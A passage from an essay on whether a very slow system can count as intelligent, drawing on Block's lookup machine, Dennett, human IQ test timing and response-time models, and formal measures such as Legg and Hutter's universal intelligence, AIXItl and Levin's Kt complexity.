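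An engineer can slow a program by a factor of a million by pausing it so that it runs for only one microsecond in every second. Few people think that a pause makes anybody less intelligent. A chess player who has an operation under general anaesthetic during a long correspondence game is as good a player afterwards as before, assuming the operation goes well. The pauses leave no trace in the program, so they have no effects that could accumulate. This answers the objection that many harmless pauses could add up to a harmful one, as the loss of many single hairs adds up to baldness. Hair loss accumulates because each lost hair leaves fewer on the head.

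One can also naturally think of speed as a property of hardware. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), Ned Block describes an AND gate, a basic computer component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, built from a cat and three mice. If the cat sees two mice come out, it pulls on its leash hard enough to open a gate, which lets the third mouse reach some cheese. This device is computationally equivalent to an electrical AND gate. A computer made of such gates would be extremely slow, but it could run the same programs. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker similarly writes that the underlying circuits affect how quickly and easily programs do things, even if they don't determine exactly what the programs do.

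Block would not accept the emulation as a clear case of intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he doubts that a machine is thinking if it only works out what your neurons would do next. He says such a machine manipulates descriptions of your thinking, and it isn't obvious that doing so is itself thinking. But he would have the same doubt about a fast emulation, so he gives no reason to treat slowness as evidence against intelligence.

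A weakness of the argument is that the two emulations have the same thoughts only if they receive the same inputs at the same points in their thinking. If the slow one is connected to an ordinary camera, a whole day passes in less than a tenth of a second of its own time, and it will have the thoughts of somebody staring at a flickering light. To give it the original person's thoughts, the scientists have to slow down whatever it sees or show it something that stays put, such as a written question. The argument therefore supports the claim that a slow mind can be intelligent only for things that don't change while it thinks, because otherwise the slow emulation doesn't have the same thoughts.

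Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats speed and quality as separate ways in which a mind could surpass ours. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything that a human mind can do, only much faster, and the simplest example is a sped-up emulation. If speeding up an emulation changes only its speed, slowing it down should also change only its speed, which would support the view that a very slow mind can be intelligent. But Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so a brilliant mind that took a thousand years to answer would not qualify.

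Reynolds mostly agrees that a very slow thinker can be intelligent. He thinks of general intelligence as a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold the cluster together when something disturbs it. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas a system without long-term memory can't build on its experience. Speed, he writes, "helps but isn't constitutive". In his illustrative weights, he gives speed 6%, the smallest share of the ten abilities, and reasoning 14%, the largest.

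Reynolds takes these weights mainly from data on how closely each ability correlates with general ability in people. Since people differ in speed by small factors, he can't learn much from the data about a factor of a million. He also grants that losing speed "degrades performance everywhere". Ideally he would measure an ability's importance by damaging it and seeing what happens to the rest, but nobody can ethically do this to people. The experiment is easy for a program's speed, since anyone can run the program on a slower chip. But the result would depend on the tests' time limits. With no limits, none of the other scores would change, and with strict limits on every test, every score would eventually fall to zero.

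### Slow hardware and slow methods

The emulation is slow because its computer is slow. A system can also be slow because it uses an inefficient method, and then a faster computer may hardly help.

Block's 1995 paper describes a program that multiplies *m* by *n* by starting from zero and adding *m* to it *n* times. This always gives the right answer. The long multiplication that children learn at school takes about *d*² single-digit multiplications for two numbers of *d* digits. To compare the two methods, we could run repeated addition on a computer that does a billion steps per second and long multiplication on one that does only a thousand.

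| Digits in each number | Repeated addition on the fast computer (longest case) | Long multiplication on the slow computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 microsecond | 9 milliseconds |
| 8 | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 12 | 17 minutes | 0.14 seconds |
| 20 | 3,200 years | 0.4 seconds |

The fast computer runs a million times faster than the slow one. With three-digit numbers, it finishes about 9,000 times sooner. With twenty-digit numbers, it needs more than 3,000 years, while the slow one finishes in under half a second.

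The slowdown factor *r* behaves differently in the two cases. An emulation that runs a million times too slowly has an *r* of a million on easy problems and on hard ones. For repeated addition, *r* goes up nearly tenfold with every extra digit. Someone who times a system on a single problem can't tell whether it has a good method on a bad computer or a bad method on a good one, but timings at several problem sizes can help her find out. If *r* stays about the same, she should suspect the hardware, and if it keeps climbing, the method. (This isn't foolproof, because *r* can also climb when a computer runs out of memory.)

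Brute-force chess is a purer example of a bad method. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and a computer examines a billion positions per second. To look ten moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, it must examine about 590 trillion positions, which takes a week. Looking twenty moves ahead would take about 11 trillion years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could search only about four moves further in the same time.

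A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly if it ever finished. Yet it would need only a few lines of code plus the rules of chess, and would contain no information about which moves are worth considering. (AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computation, is a more extreme case.) Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. If they are right, the program is slow because it lacks the ability to narrow its search, and without that ability it isn't intelligent.

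### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's most famous example is a machine that looks up every reply instead of working it out. Its programmers store every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks make sense. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine does as well as a person in an hour of typing, but Block credits it with only "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness comes from its programmers.

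The machine is too big to exist. In his paper, Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Its size would also make it slow. Even if each conversation took up only a cube one Planck length on each side, the smallest length that physicists normally consider, a signal from the centre of the store would need around 10⁴⁴⁹ years to reach the edge. In his 1995 paper, Block says that no machine could ever access the strings in anything like real time.

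Block doesn't think this helps the machine's critics. He is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. How much information fits into a given space and how fast it travels are questions of physics, not psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, he points out, the whole store might fit inside something the size of a human head. That machine could answer as quickly as a person, but he thinks it would be just as stupid as a slow one, because the processing is too simple in both.

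Dennett heard an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978 and proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, takes up this idea. The size of a lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while the needs of another program that gives the same replies might grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of the length. Aaronson finds it very interesting that this difference might separate a system that thinks from one that merely produces the same words. On Block's figures, each extra sentence makes the table 10¹⁵ times bigger, so a one-hour conversation needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries and a two-hour conversation needs 10³⁰⁰⁰, whereas a person can talk for the extra hour without a bigger brain.

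As a sign of intelligence, the rate at which solving time grows with problem size has an advantage over solving time itself, because it doesn't depend much on the hardware. A new chip can cut a computation from a thousand years to one, but it doesn't replace repeated addition with long multiplication, which takes far less extra time as the numbers get longer.

Block has a good reply to Dennett's requirement that an intelligent system avoid exponential growth. If Dennett means that the system must avoid it altogether, people may fail the test, since for all anyone knows the processing behind human thought also grows exponentially on large enough problems, and people manage because most problems are small. If he means only that the system must postpone the growth for long enough, a cut-down lookup machine with some added tricks might pass. Block also notes that anyone who accepts the requirement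 is no longer judging systems by their replies alone but also by how they produce them, which is what he wanted.

I don't think this defeats Aaronson's point, because growth can be good evidence about a method without being the definition of intelligence.

If *r* climbs steeply, the tester has learned something about how the system works, even if people's times would also climb on much larger problems.

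The three examples come out differently depending on what someone requires of an intelligent system:

| System | Right answers, however late | Right answers in time | Right answers by a method that scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup machine in a universe where it replies at once | Intelligent | Intelligent | Not intelligent |
| Human emulation slowed a million times, in our world | Intelligent | Not intelligent | Intelligent |
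| Brute-force chess search on a real computer | Intelligent (at chess) | Not intelligent | Not intelligent |

Jagrsw's parallel search on Commodore 64s belongs in the bottom row, so the slowed emulation is a much better test of whether lateness alone is the problem.

### If the world slows down too

Dennett doesn't think intelligence requires any particular speed. If everything that mattered in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, he says, an intelligent being could slow down by the same factor without any loss. If somebody then brought that being to our universe, it would be "worse than moronic".

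Let *T* be the time a system needs to respond to an event, and *D* the time after which a response is useless. The system copes if *T* ≤ *D*. When everything slows down by the same factor, *T* and *D* grow together and the system copes just as well as before. Dennett is surely right about this. If the whole universe, clocks included, ran a million times more slowly, nobody would notice, and it would be absurd to say everyone had become stupid.

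But deadlines in our own universe vary widely. *D* is a fraction of a second for a tennis player, some years for a forester and unlimited for a mathematician whose successors are willing to wait. The slowed emulation would be hopeless at tennis. It could do something about the next ice age, because ten thousand years' warning would give it the equivalent of more than three and a half days to think. If intelligence depends on *T*/*D*, the emulation is intelligent about some things and not about others. In a written test without a time limit, *D* is however long the examiner is willing to wait.

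Letting the surroundings decide also seems odd. Suppose the emulation is of a mathematician in a simulated study that runs as slowly as she does. When she drops her pen, it seems to her to fall at normal speed, and by Dennett's standard she has a mind. While her eyes are closed to think about a proof, an engineer disconnects the study and connects her to cameras in a busy street. Nothing in her thinking changes until she opens her eyes, yet if the surroundings decide, she stopped being intelligent when the engineer made the switch.

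A defender of slow minds would say that the mathematician still has the ability and has only lost the opportunity to use it. Block says something like this about paralysed people and brains in vats, who have the capacity to respond sensibly but lack the means to exercise it. Dennett could answer that paralysis leaves a person's thinking intact, whereas the mathematician's thinking is itself too slow for the street. The dispute is then whether a thought's speed is a property of the thought itself or of the machinery that carries it out.

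### What each side has to give up

Three claims about slow minds each look reasonable, but they can't all be true:

- **Same thinking:** two systems that run the same program are equally intelligent, however fast they run it.
- **Coping:** a system that can't respond in time to anything around it isn't intelligent.
- **Slow twins:** some program makes a fast computer intelligent, but runs so slowly on another computer that this one can't respond in time to anything around it.

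Searle can reject the claim about slow twins because he denies that a program could make any computer intelligent. Any program can run on slower hardware, so everyone else will find the claim hard to deny and will have to give up one of the other two.

People who think speed is essential to intelligence have to give up the claim that systems that do the same thinking are equally intelligent. They must accept that an engineer could make a system less intelligent by slowing its clock, even if every step of its reasoning stayed the same, and that customers who pay extra for faster service from the same language model are buying intelligence, despite what Anthropic's documentation says. Dennett also gives up this claim, and on his view the engineer could make the system less intelligent without changing it, by speeding up everything around it.

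People who think a slow mind is no less intelligent have to give up the claim about coping. They must accept that a system could be as intelligent as Einstein and never do anything in time. If it were slow enough, nobody would live to see it answer a question, so the only evidence of its intelligence would come from looking at how it works.

The claim about coping seems easier to give up. People already distinguish between a slow mind and a bad one, as Dennett does in his question about Parkinson's disease, and the claim is least plausible for questions that have no deadline. But giving it up settles only whether a slow system can be intelligent at all. Block explicitly uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, whereas the AGI score measures degrees of intelligence. If two students get full marks in the same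 exam, one in twenty minutes and the other in three hours, many teachers would call the quicker one brighter without doubting that the other can think. Someone can therefore grant that the slowed emulation has a mind and still give it a lower score.

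## How human intelligence tests treat time

People who test human intelligence also have to decide whether time counts. Wim van der Linden, who studies the statistics of mental tests, asks in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009) why anyone should treat two performances with the same number of right answers as equal when one took much less time. The makers of IQ tests have mostly compromised by timing some tasks, leaving others untimed and adding up the results.

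### Speed tests and power tests

Harold Gulliksen's textbook *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950) described two ideal kinds of test. A pure *speed test* has an unlimited supply of items so easy that everybody gets them right, so people differ only in speed. The examiner can either count the items a person finishes in two minutes or time how long that person takes to finish fifty. If nobody makes a mistake, both scores carry the same information. A pure *power test* has a fixed number of items of varying difficulty and no time limit, and only right answers count. The thousand-year system could get full marks on a power test but would score zero on a two-minute speed test.

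Van der Linden thinks real tests always mix speed and power. People sometimes get easy items wrong, and Gulliksen's rules for speed tests don't cover a quick wrong answer. People also differ in how long they take over hard items, which a power test ignores. The mixture has practical reasons too. A school class has to finish together, and time pressure is a simple way to separate people who would all get the easy items right.

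In 1937 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a definition of ability that does not penalize slowness. As van der Linden recounts, Thurstone defined a person's ability as the level of difficulty at which she has an even chance of doing a task "in infinite time". He defined speed separately, as the number of tasks she completes per unit of time.

### Processing speed in an IQ score

The AGI score takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in layers. Many versions put general ability, or *g*, at the top. The broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities are below those. One broad ability is *processing speed*, which means speed on simple, repetitive tasks such as comparing symbols. Reaction and decision speed is a separate broad ability, and neither includes the time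 someone needs for a difficult problem.

The best-known IQ tests are the Wechsler scales. The fourth edition of the adult test, which its publisher replaced with a fifth in 2024, has ten core subtests. The *full-scale IQ* combines all ten, while the *General Ability Index* combines only the six that measure verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning.

| Subtest | Area | Time limit | In the General Ability Index? |
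|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Verbal comprehension | None | Yes |
| Vocabulary | Verbal comprehension | None | Yes |
| Information | Verbal comprehension | None | Yes |
| Block Design | Perceptual reasoning | Yes, with bonus points for speed on harder items | Yes |
| Matrix Reasoning | Perceptual reasoning | None | Yes |
| Visual Puzzles | Perceptual reasoning | 20 or 30 seconds per item | Yes |
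| Digit Span | Working memory | None | No |
| Arithmetic | Working memory | 30 seconds per item | No |
| Symbol Search | Processing speed | Two minutes in all | No |
| Coding | Processing speed | Two minutes in all | No |

Processing speed therefore makes up a fifth of the full-scale IQ, twice its share of the AGI score. In the current children's version it makes up a seventh. The General Ability Index excludes processing speed, but two of its six subtests have time limits.

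Clinicians usually start with the full-scale IQ because it covers more abilities. They turn to the General Ability Index when somebody reasons much better than she copies symbols or holds digits in mind, which is common in people with attention disorders, learning disabilities or a motor impairment. Schools that select gifted children often use it for the same reason. A child with a hand tremor may do badly at Coding, a timed test of drawing symbols, but hardly anyone would conclude that she reasons badly. If a patient has become slow after a brain injury, however, the slowness is part of what the clinician wants to find, and a score that leaves it out can hide the damage. Clinicians are also wary of using the index alone to diagnose intellectual disability, since it may overstate how capable the person is in daily life. Whether they count speed therefore depends on why the person is slow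 and what the score is for.

The full-scale IQ is an additive score, and it would treat an extremely slow system much as the AGI score does. Each subtest has a scaled score from 1 to 19, with 10 as the average for the person's age. Suppose the thousand-year system got 19 on the five untimed subtests and 1 on the five timed ones. Its scores would add up to 100, the same total as a person who is average at everything, so its IQ would be 100, although no examiner would report an IQ for such an uneven profile. Its General Ability Index would be about 120, assuming the six subtests correlate with one another at about 0.5. Slowing down further would change neither number. Psychologists can tolerate this flaw because no human test taker is anywhere near that slow.

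### Quicker people tend to score higher

These tests include speed partly because it correlates with other abilities. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, pooled 172 studies covering 53,542 participants. People who scored higher on intelligence tests also tended to be quicker on measures of mental speed, and for some measures this relation seemed to strengthen as the speeded tasks became more complex.

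One much-studied measure is *inspection time*, the shortest glimpse somebody needs to tell two things apart. In the standard task, which *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?* describes, two vertical lines of different lengths appear briefly on a screen, and the participant indicates which is longer. Participants don't need to answer quickly, so their dexterity doesn't affect the result. The experimenter looks for the exposure time at which the participant is right, say, 90% of the time. The average inspection time was about 50 milliseconds in *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*.

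Grudnik and Kranzler's meta-analysis of 92 studies, cited in *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*, found an average correlation of −0.30 between inspection time and IQ. The correlation is negative because people with higher IQs need shorter glimpses. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in IQ that inspection time accounts for, about 9%. After correction for measurement error and for the narrow range of ability in many samples, the correlation is −0.51 and the share is about 26%. That is a lot for a task that consists of looking at two lines, but it leaves most of the variation in IQ unexplained.

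*Binet's Error* describes a popular explanation that compares people to computers. On tasks this easy, everybody supposedly runs the same program, so those with a faster processor finish sooner. A faster processor would also help with every other mental task, producing general intelligence. The main rival explanation is that people differ in how well they control their own thinking, which also affects every task. A correlation can't show which explanation is right. But the processor theory is hard to reconcile with the fact that people who train on speed tasks get faster at them without getting better at tests they haven't practised, as Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) note in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*.

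### Hard problems reverse the pattern

In 1990 Neubauer found that people who scored higher on a set of figural reasoning tasks were faster on the easy tasks and slower on the hard ones. These two tendencies cancelled out, so he found no correlation between score and time taken across the whole set.

In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) studied 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German field trial of an international survey of adult skills. Participants did reading tasks and solved problems that involved finding and using information with a computer, for instance on web pages. The chance of success was about 65% on an average reading task and about 33% on an average computer problem. The researchers estimated how the log-odds of a right answer changed with the logarithm of the time taken. The coefficient was −0.61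 for reading, so quick answers were more often right, and +0.56 for problem solving, so slow answers were more often right.

Difficulty also mattered within each domain. Faster responses went with success most strongly when a good reader had an easy text (a coefficient of −1.90 for time), but slower responses were slightly more successful when a poor reader had a hard one (+0.55). Goldhammer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing automatic from controlled thinking. Practised readers recognise words without effort, so if they are slow, something has probably gone wrong. Solving a new problem takes planning and checking, and people who skip these steps make mistakes.

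In these results, spending more time was associated with success after the model had allowed for each person's skill, and in problem solving this association was weaker among the skilled. That doesn't quite show that abler people are slower. More direct evidence comes from a study of 2,000 Finnish youths, summarised in *Automatic for the kids*, in which those who reasoned better both solved more complex problems and took longer over them. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* found the same tendency in digital reading tasks, although it was slight.

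Schirner and colleagues studied 1,176 young American adults who had taken a test with 24 visual patterns to complete. The patterns get harder as the test goes on, and there is no time limit. High scorers took much longer over their right answers, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number of right answers and the median time spent on them. But the examiner stops the test after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers see more of the hard patterns, which take everybody longer. To remove this effect, the researchers compared times on each pattern separately. High scorers gave their right answers faster on the first eight patterns and more slowly on the other sixteen.

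Some of the remaining difference may come from guessing. The test is multiple choice, so a low scorer who gives up on a hard pattern and picks an answer at random will sometimes get a very quick correct answer. The researchers prefer an explanation based on the brain. They simulated brain networks for 650 of the participants, and the networks of better scorers made slower, more accurate decisions. The researchers admit that many other mechanisms could explain the same data.

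The same participants also took two short tests of speed on simple tasks. Scores on these tests correlated with general ability (0.43 and 0.25), in line with the earlier research, but had almost no correlation with the time people took to solve the patterns (0.03 and −0.04). A person's speed on simple tasks was therefore a very poor predictor of how long they would spend on a hard problem. The speed part of the AGI score, which uses ten simple tasks, may have the same limitation.

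### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Almost anyone who rushes makes more mistakes. Psychologists call this the *speed-accuracy trade-off*, and it describes one person working at different speeds, not differences between people. Suppose Ann gets 80% right at 20 seconds per question and 90% at 40 seconds, while Ben gets 60% right at 40 seconds and 70% at 80. Both do better by slowing down, but if each works at their faster pace, Ann is both quicker and more accurate than Ben. A researcher who plotted only those two points might conclude that rushing improves accuracy. Van der Linden stresses that the trade-off can be observed only by making the same person speed up or slow down.

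GPT-6 Astra's five effort settings trace a similar curve for a machine. They also illustrate his warning that scores rank people by ability only if everyone works at the same speed, because otherwise a score partly reflects how fast each person chose to work.

It is less clear how much extra time can achieve. In a model by the psychologist Edward Roskam, which van der Linden reviews, the odds of a right answer grow in proportion to the time spent:

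*P*/(1 − *P*) = *t* × *e*^(*θ* − *b*),

where *P* is the probability of a right answer, *t* the time, *θ* the person's mental speed and *b* the difficulty of the question. Somebody with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one minute would have a 99.99% chance after a million minutes, or 1.9 years. If that were true, any mind could solve anything by waiting. It is a reasonable description of a search that is bound to hit the answer eventually, but a bad one of a vocabulary test, since nobody remembers a word she has never met by thinking about it for two years. Wang and Hanson's alternative (2005) has a ceiling. As the time grows, the chance of success rises only to a level that depends on the person's ability and the question.

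### Ability and speed as two quantities

Van der Linden (2005) argues in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* that people work at a fairly steady pace on a well-designed test, so the tester can estimate one ability and one speed for each person without building the trade-off between speed and accuracy into the model.

The part for speed starts from the idea that the time for a task is the amount of work in it divided by the speed of the worker. One person may add 375 and 229 in 9 seconds while another takes 13 seconds to add 58, 79, 375 and 229. The second took longer but may well be faster, because the sum was longer. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

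ln *T*ᵢⱼ = *β*ᵢ − *τ*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

- *T*ᵢⱼ is the time that person *j* takes over question *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- *β*ᵢ is the question's *time intensity*, the amount of work it requires.
- *τ*ⱼ is the person's speed. A higher value means shorter times on every question.
- *ε*ᵢⱼ is random variation, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/*α*ᵢ. The larger *α*ᵢ is, the more closely the times on that question reflect people's speed.

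Time intensity is different from difficulty. The longer sum takes more time, but anybody who can do the short one can probably do both. Difficulty therefore belongs to a second equation, for the probability of a right answer:

*P*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)))

Here *θ*ⱼ is the person's ability, *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty, *c*ᵢ is the chance that someone of very low ability guesses correctly, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates more able from less able people. The model is hierarchical because a second level describes how ability and speed vary together across people, and how difficulty and time intensity vary together across questions.

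The second level is necessary because raw times can mislead. In an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to people who are doing well, van der Linden and his co-workers found that abler people took substantially longer, even though ability and speed were uncorrelated. The abler people took longer because their questions needed more work.

Once the model has made this correction, the correlation between speed and ability still varies from test to test. Van der Linden (2009) lists these results, among others:

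| Test | Correlation between speed and ability |
|---|---|
| US accountancy exam | 0.30 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic test for US military recruits | 0.04 |
| Quantitative part of a business-school admission test | −0.25 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 |

He suspects that more able people manage their time better, hurrying when the limit is tight and slowing down when there is plenty of time. Effort may also matter. Goldhammer and colleagues cite a reasoning test in which people who cared more about the result worked more slowly, and slower people did better. If either explanation is right, these correlations partly reflect how people behave in exams.

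The slowdown factor fits easily into the model. If a typical person has *τ* = 0 and takes one minute to answer a question, someone with *τ* = 0.69 needs half a minute. The thousand-year system, with an *r* of 526 million, has a *τ* of about −20. It can still have the highest *θ* of all the test-takers, because *τ* doesn't appear in the equation for right answers. A tester who wants a single score has to combine *θ* and *τ*, and the model contains no rule for doing so. Other scoring methods do have such rules. One of them, signed residual time, gives credit for time left over after a right answer and deducts it after a wrong one.

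### From people to machines

Psychologists' definitions of intelligence disagree about time. One definition, which 52 professors signed in the 1990s, includes the ability to "learn quickly". In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose a definition for both people and machines that doesn't mention time: the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully.

The correlations between speed and ability can't settle whether speed should count toward general intelligence, because they come from people, whose speed and ability have common causes. According to Sheppard and Vernon's review, much of the correlation between IQ and mental speed comes from genetic factors that affect both. A program and the chip it runs on have no such connection, so a slower chip lowers *τ* without changing the answers.

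Human speeds also cover a narrow range. Van der Linden reports the times of two arbitrarily chosen students on the first 15 questions of a science and mathematics test. One took 347 seconds in all and got seven right. The other took 669 seconds, less than twice as long, and got eight right. A correlation from such data applies to people whose speeds differ by factors like two, and can't be extrapolated to a factor of 526 million.

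Extrapolating anyway gives absurd results. Suppose that one standard deviation of speed among people is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.65. The thousand-year system is about 40 standard deviations slower than the average person. Using the correlation from the accountancy exam, its predicted ability is 12 standard deviations below average, an IQ of about −80. Using the correlation from the Natural World Assessment Test, its predicted ability is 26 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 490.

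## Formal measures of intelligence with and without a time cost

These absurd results come from applying facts about people to a system that is nothing like a person. A mathematical definition of intelligence should avoid this problem because it covers every possible system from the start. Computer scientists have proposed several such definitions, but they disagree about time as much as philosophers do. One way to compare the definitions is to keep a system's answers the same and see how its score changes as its time per answer grows towards infinity.

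### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one idea: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that receives information and acts. An *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The universal intelligence of an agent is

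Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
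- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of it, but other weights wouldn't change how the formula treats time. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a fairly long program. A crude learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, scores higher because it can make some progress in almost any environment.

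The formula does not include time in seconds. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each of its turns. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) calls these turns "interaction steps" to avoid confusion with steps of computation.

Universal intelligence penalizes slow learning, measured in turns, but not slow thinking, as one of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. The agent chooses "up" or "down" each turn, and in turn *k* it earns a reward of 2^(−*k*) if its last two choices differed. An agent that alternates from the beginning earns the full reward, even if it thinks for a thousand years before each move. One that moves within a millisecond but repeats the same choice for ten turns before noticing the pattern loses more than 99% of the reward.

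Hutter's AIXI has the highest possible score. At each turn it considers every environment in *E* that could have produced the history so far, weights each by its simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can do this, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. An exact run of AIXI would never produce a first move, but AIXI still gets the top score because the formula takes an agent's choices as given and doesn't account for how the agent could compute them.

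*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) separates data efficiency from computation time and illustrates the difference with RSA encryption. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can read the coded message. A program that factors numbers by trying every possibility is very short, so AIXI needs hardly any information to learn decryption and would manage it within a few turns. On a real computer, the same program would be hopelessly slow. Hutter regards this separation as one of the key insights that made his theory possible.

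### "Either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. Several definitions they quote include it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, "including time". Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent already has them, and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare.

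Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They do want AI researchers to look for algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, but they treat this as an engineering goal, not as part of the definition of intelligence. For the same reason, they don't mind if an agent gets its high score from a gigantic lookup table.

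The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Real agents have limits, but this formula doesn't penalize them for those limits, because the environment doesn't change while they think. The argument about powerful computers works against a definition that requires scarce resources, but less well against one that only deducts points for delay, because the imagined machines would be extremely fast and lose very little. The rat example shows that a small brain shouldn't earn extra credit, but leaves open how to judge a rat that solves every human problem and takes a thousand years on each.

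### A time limit for AIXI

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. On each turn, it runs every program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, considering only programs that it has proved never overestimate the reward. It finds these proofs by exhaustive search.

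Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits on time *t* and program length *l*, provided that a short enough proof exists for that agent. But AIXItl itself exceeds the time limit, because it needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per turn. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about as much information as twelve letters of text, and each program gets one second. Running the programs one after another would take 2^100 seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe. If *l* were a thousand bytes, 2^*l* would be about 10^2,408.

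The search for proofs takes additional time. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an earlier paper by Hutter, the setup takes on the order of *n*² × 2^*n* steps if proofs can be up to *n* bits long. With a limit of 1,000 bits, that is about 10^307 steps before the first move.

Hutter concludes that AIXItl can be implemented directly only in toy environments, at best, and that removing the factor 2^*l* without losing generality will almost certainly be very difficult. He describes the method as inferior to human thinking "only" (his scare quotes) in computation time, not in the quality of its output. AIXItl beats every agent that answers within time *t* by taking 2^*l* times as long, which is possible only because the environment does not move on until the agent answers.

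### Adding the logarithm of time

Because *K* can't be calculated, only approached in the limit, universal intelligence is hard to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out. One way around this is to replace *K* with a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. His *Kt* complexity of an object *x* is

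*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of [*ℓ*(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*)] among all programs *p* that produce *x*,

where *ℓ*(*p*) is the program's length in bits and *t*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. A millionfold slowdown adds log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Suppose one program has 100 bits and needs 2^60 steps, which would take 37 years at a billion steps per second, while another has 130 bits and needs 2^20 steps, about a millisecond. Their totals are 160 and 150, so the longer, faster program sets the value of *Kt*. The logarithm has a natural meaning here. To find and run an unknown program by trying all the short ones takes roughly 2^*ℓ* × *t* steps, the same expression as in the running time of AIXItl, and its logarithm is *ℓ* + log₂ *t*.

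Legg and Hutter like counting running time toward a program's complexity because few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. But they propose this for the programs that describe environments, so environments that are slow to simulate would get less weight, while an agent could still take any amount of time to think.

The C-Test, an intelligence test that José Hernández-Orallo developed in the 1990s, also uses *Kt* to rate its questions. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. The time in the formula is again the time a program takes to generate the sequence, not the time a person takes to answer.

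A test designer could apply the same sum to the system that answers. The thousand-year system, with its *r* of 526 million, would then pay 29 bits, as much as for about four extra letters of program code. That sounds far too lenient. But if the designer turned complexity into a weight, as Legg and Hutter do, the weight would be

2^(−*Kt*) = 2^(−*ℓ*) / *t*,

so the thousand-year system's weight would be 526 million times smaller than that of an equally long program running at human speed. The same rule looks mild or brutal depending on whether the designer reports the logarithm. In both forms the cost of delay has no limit.

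### A test that can stop at any moment

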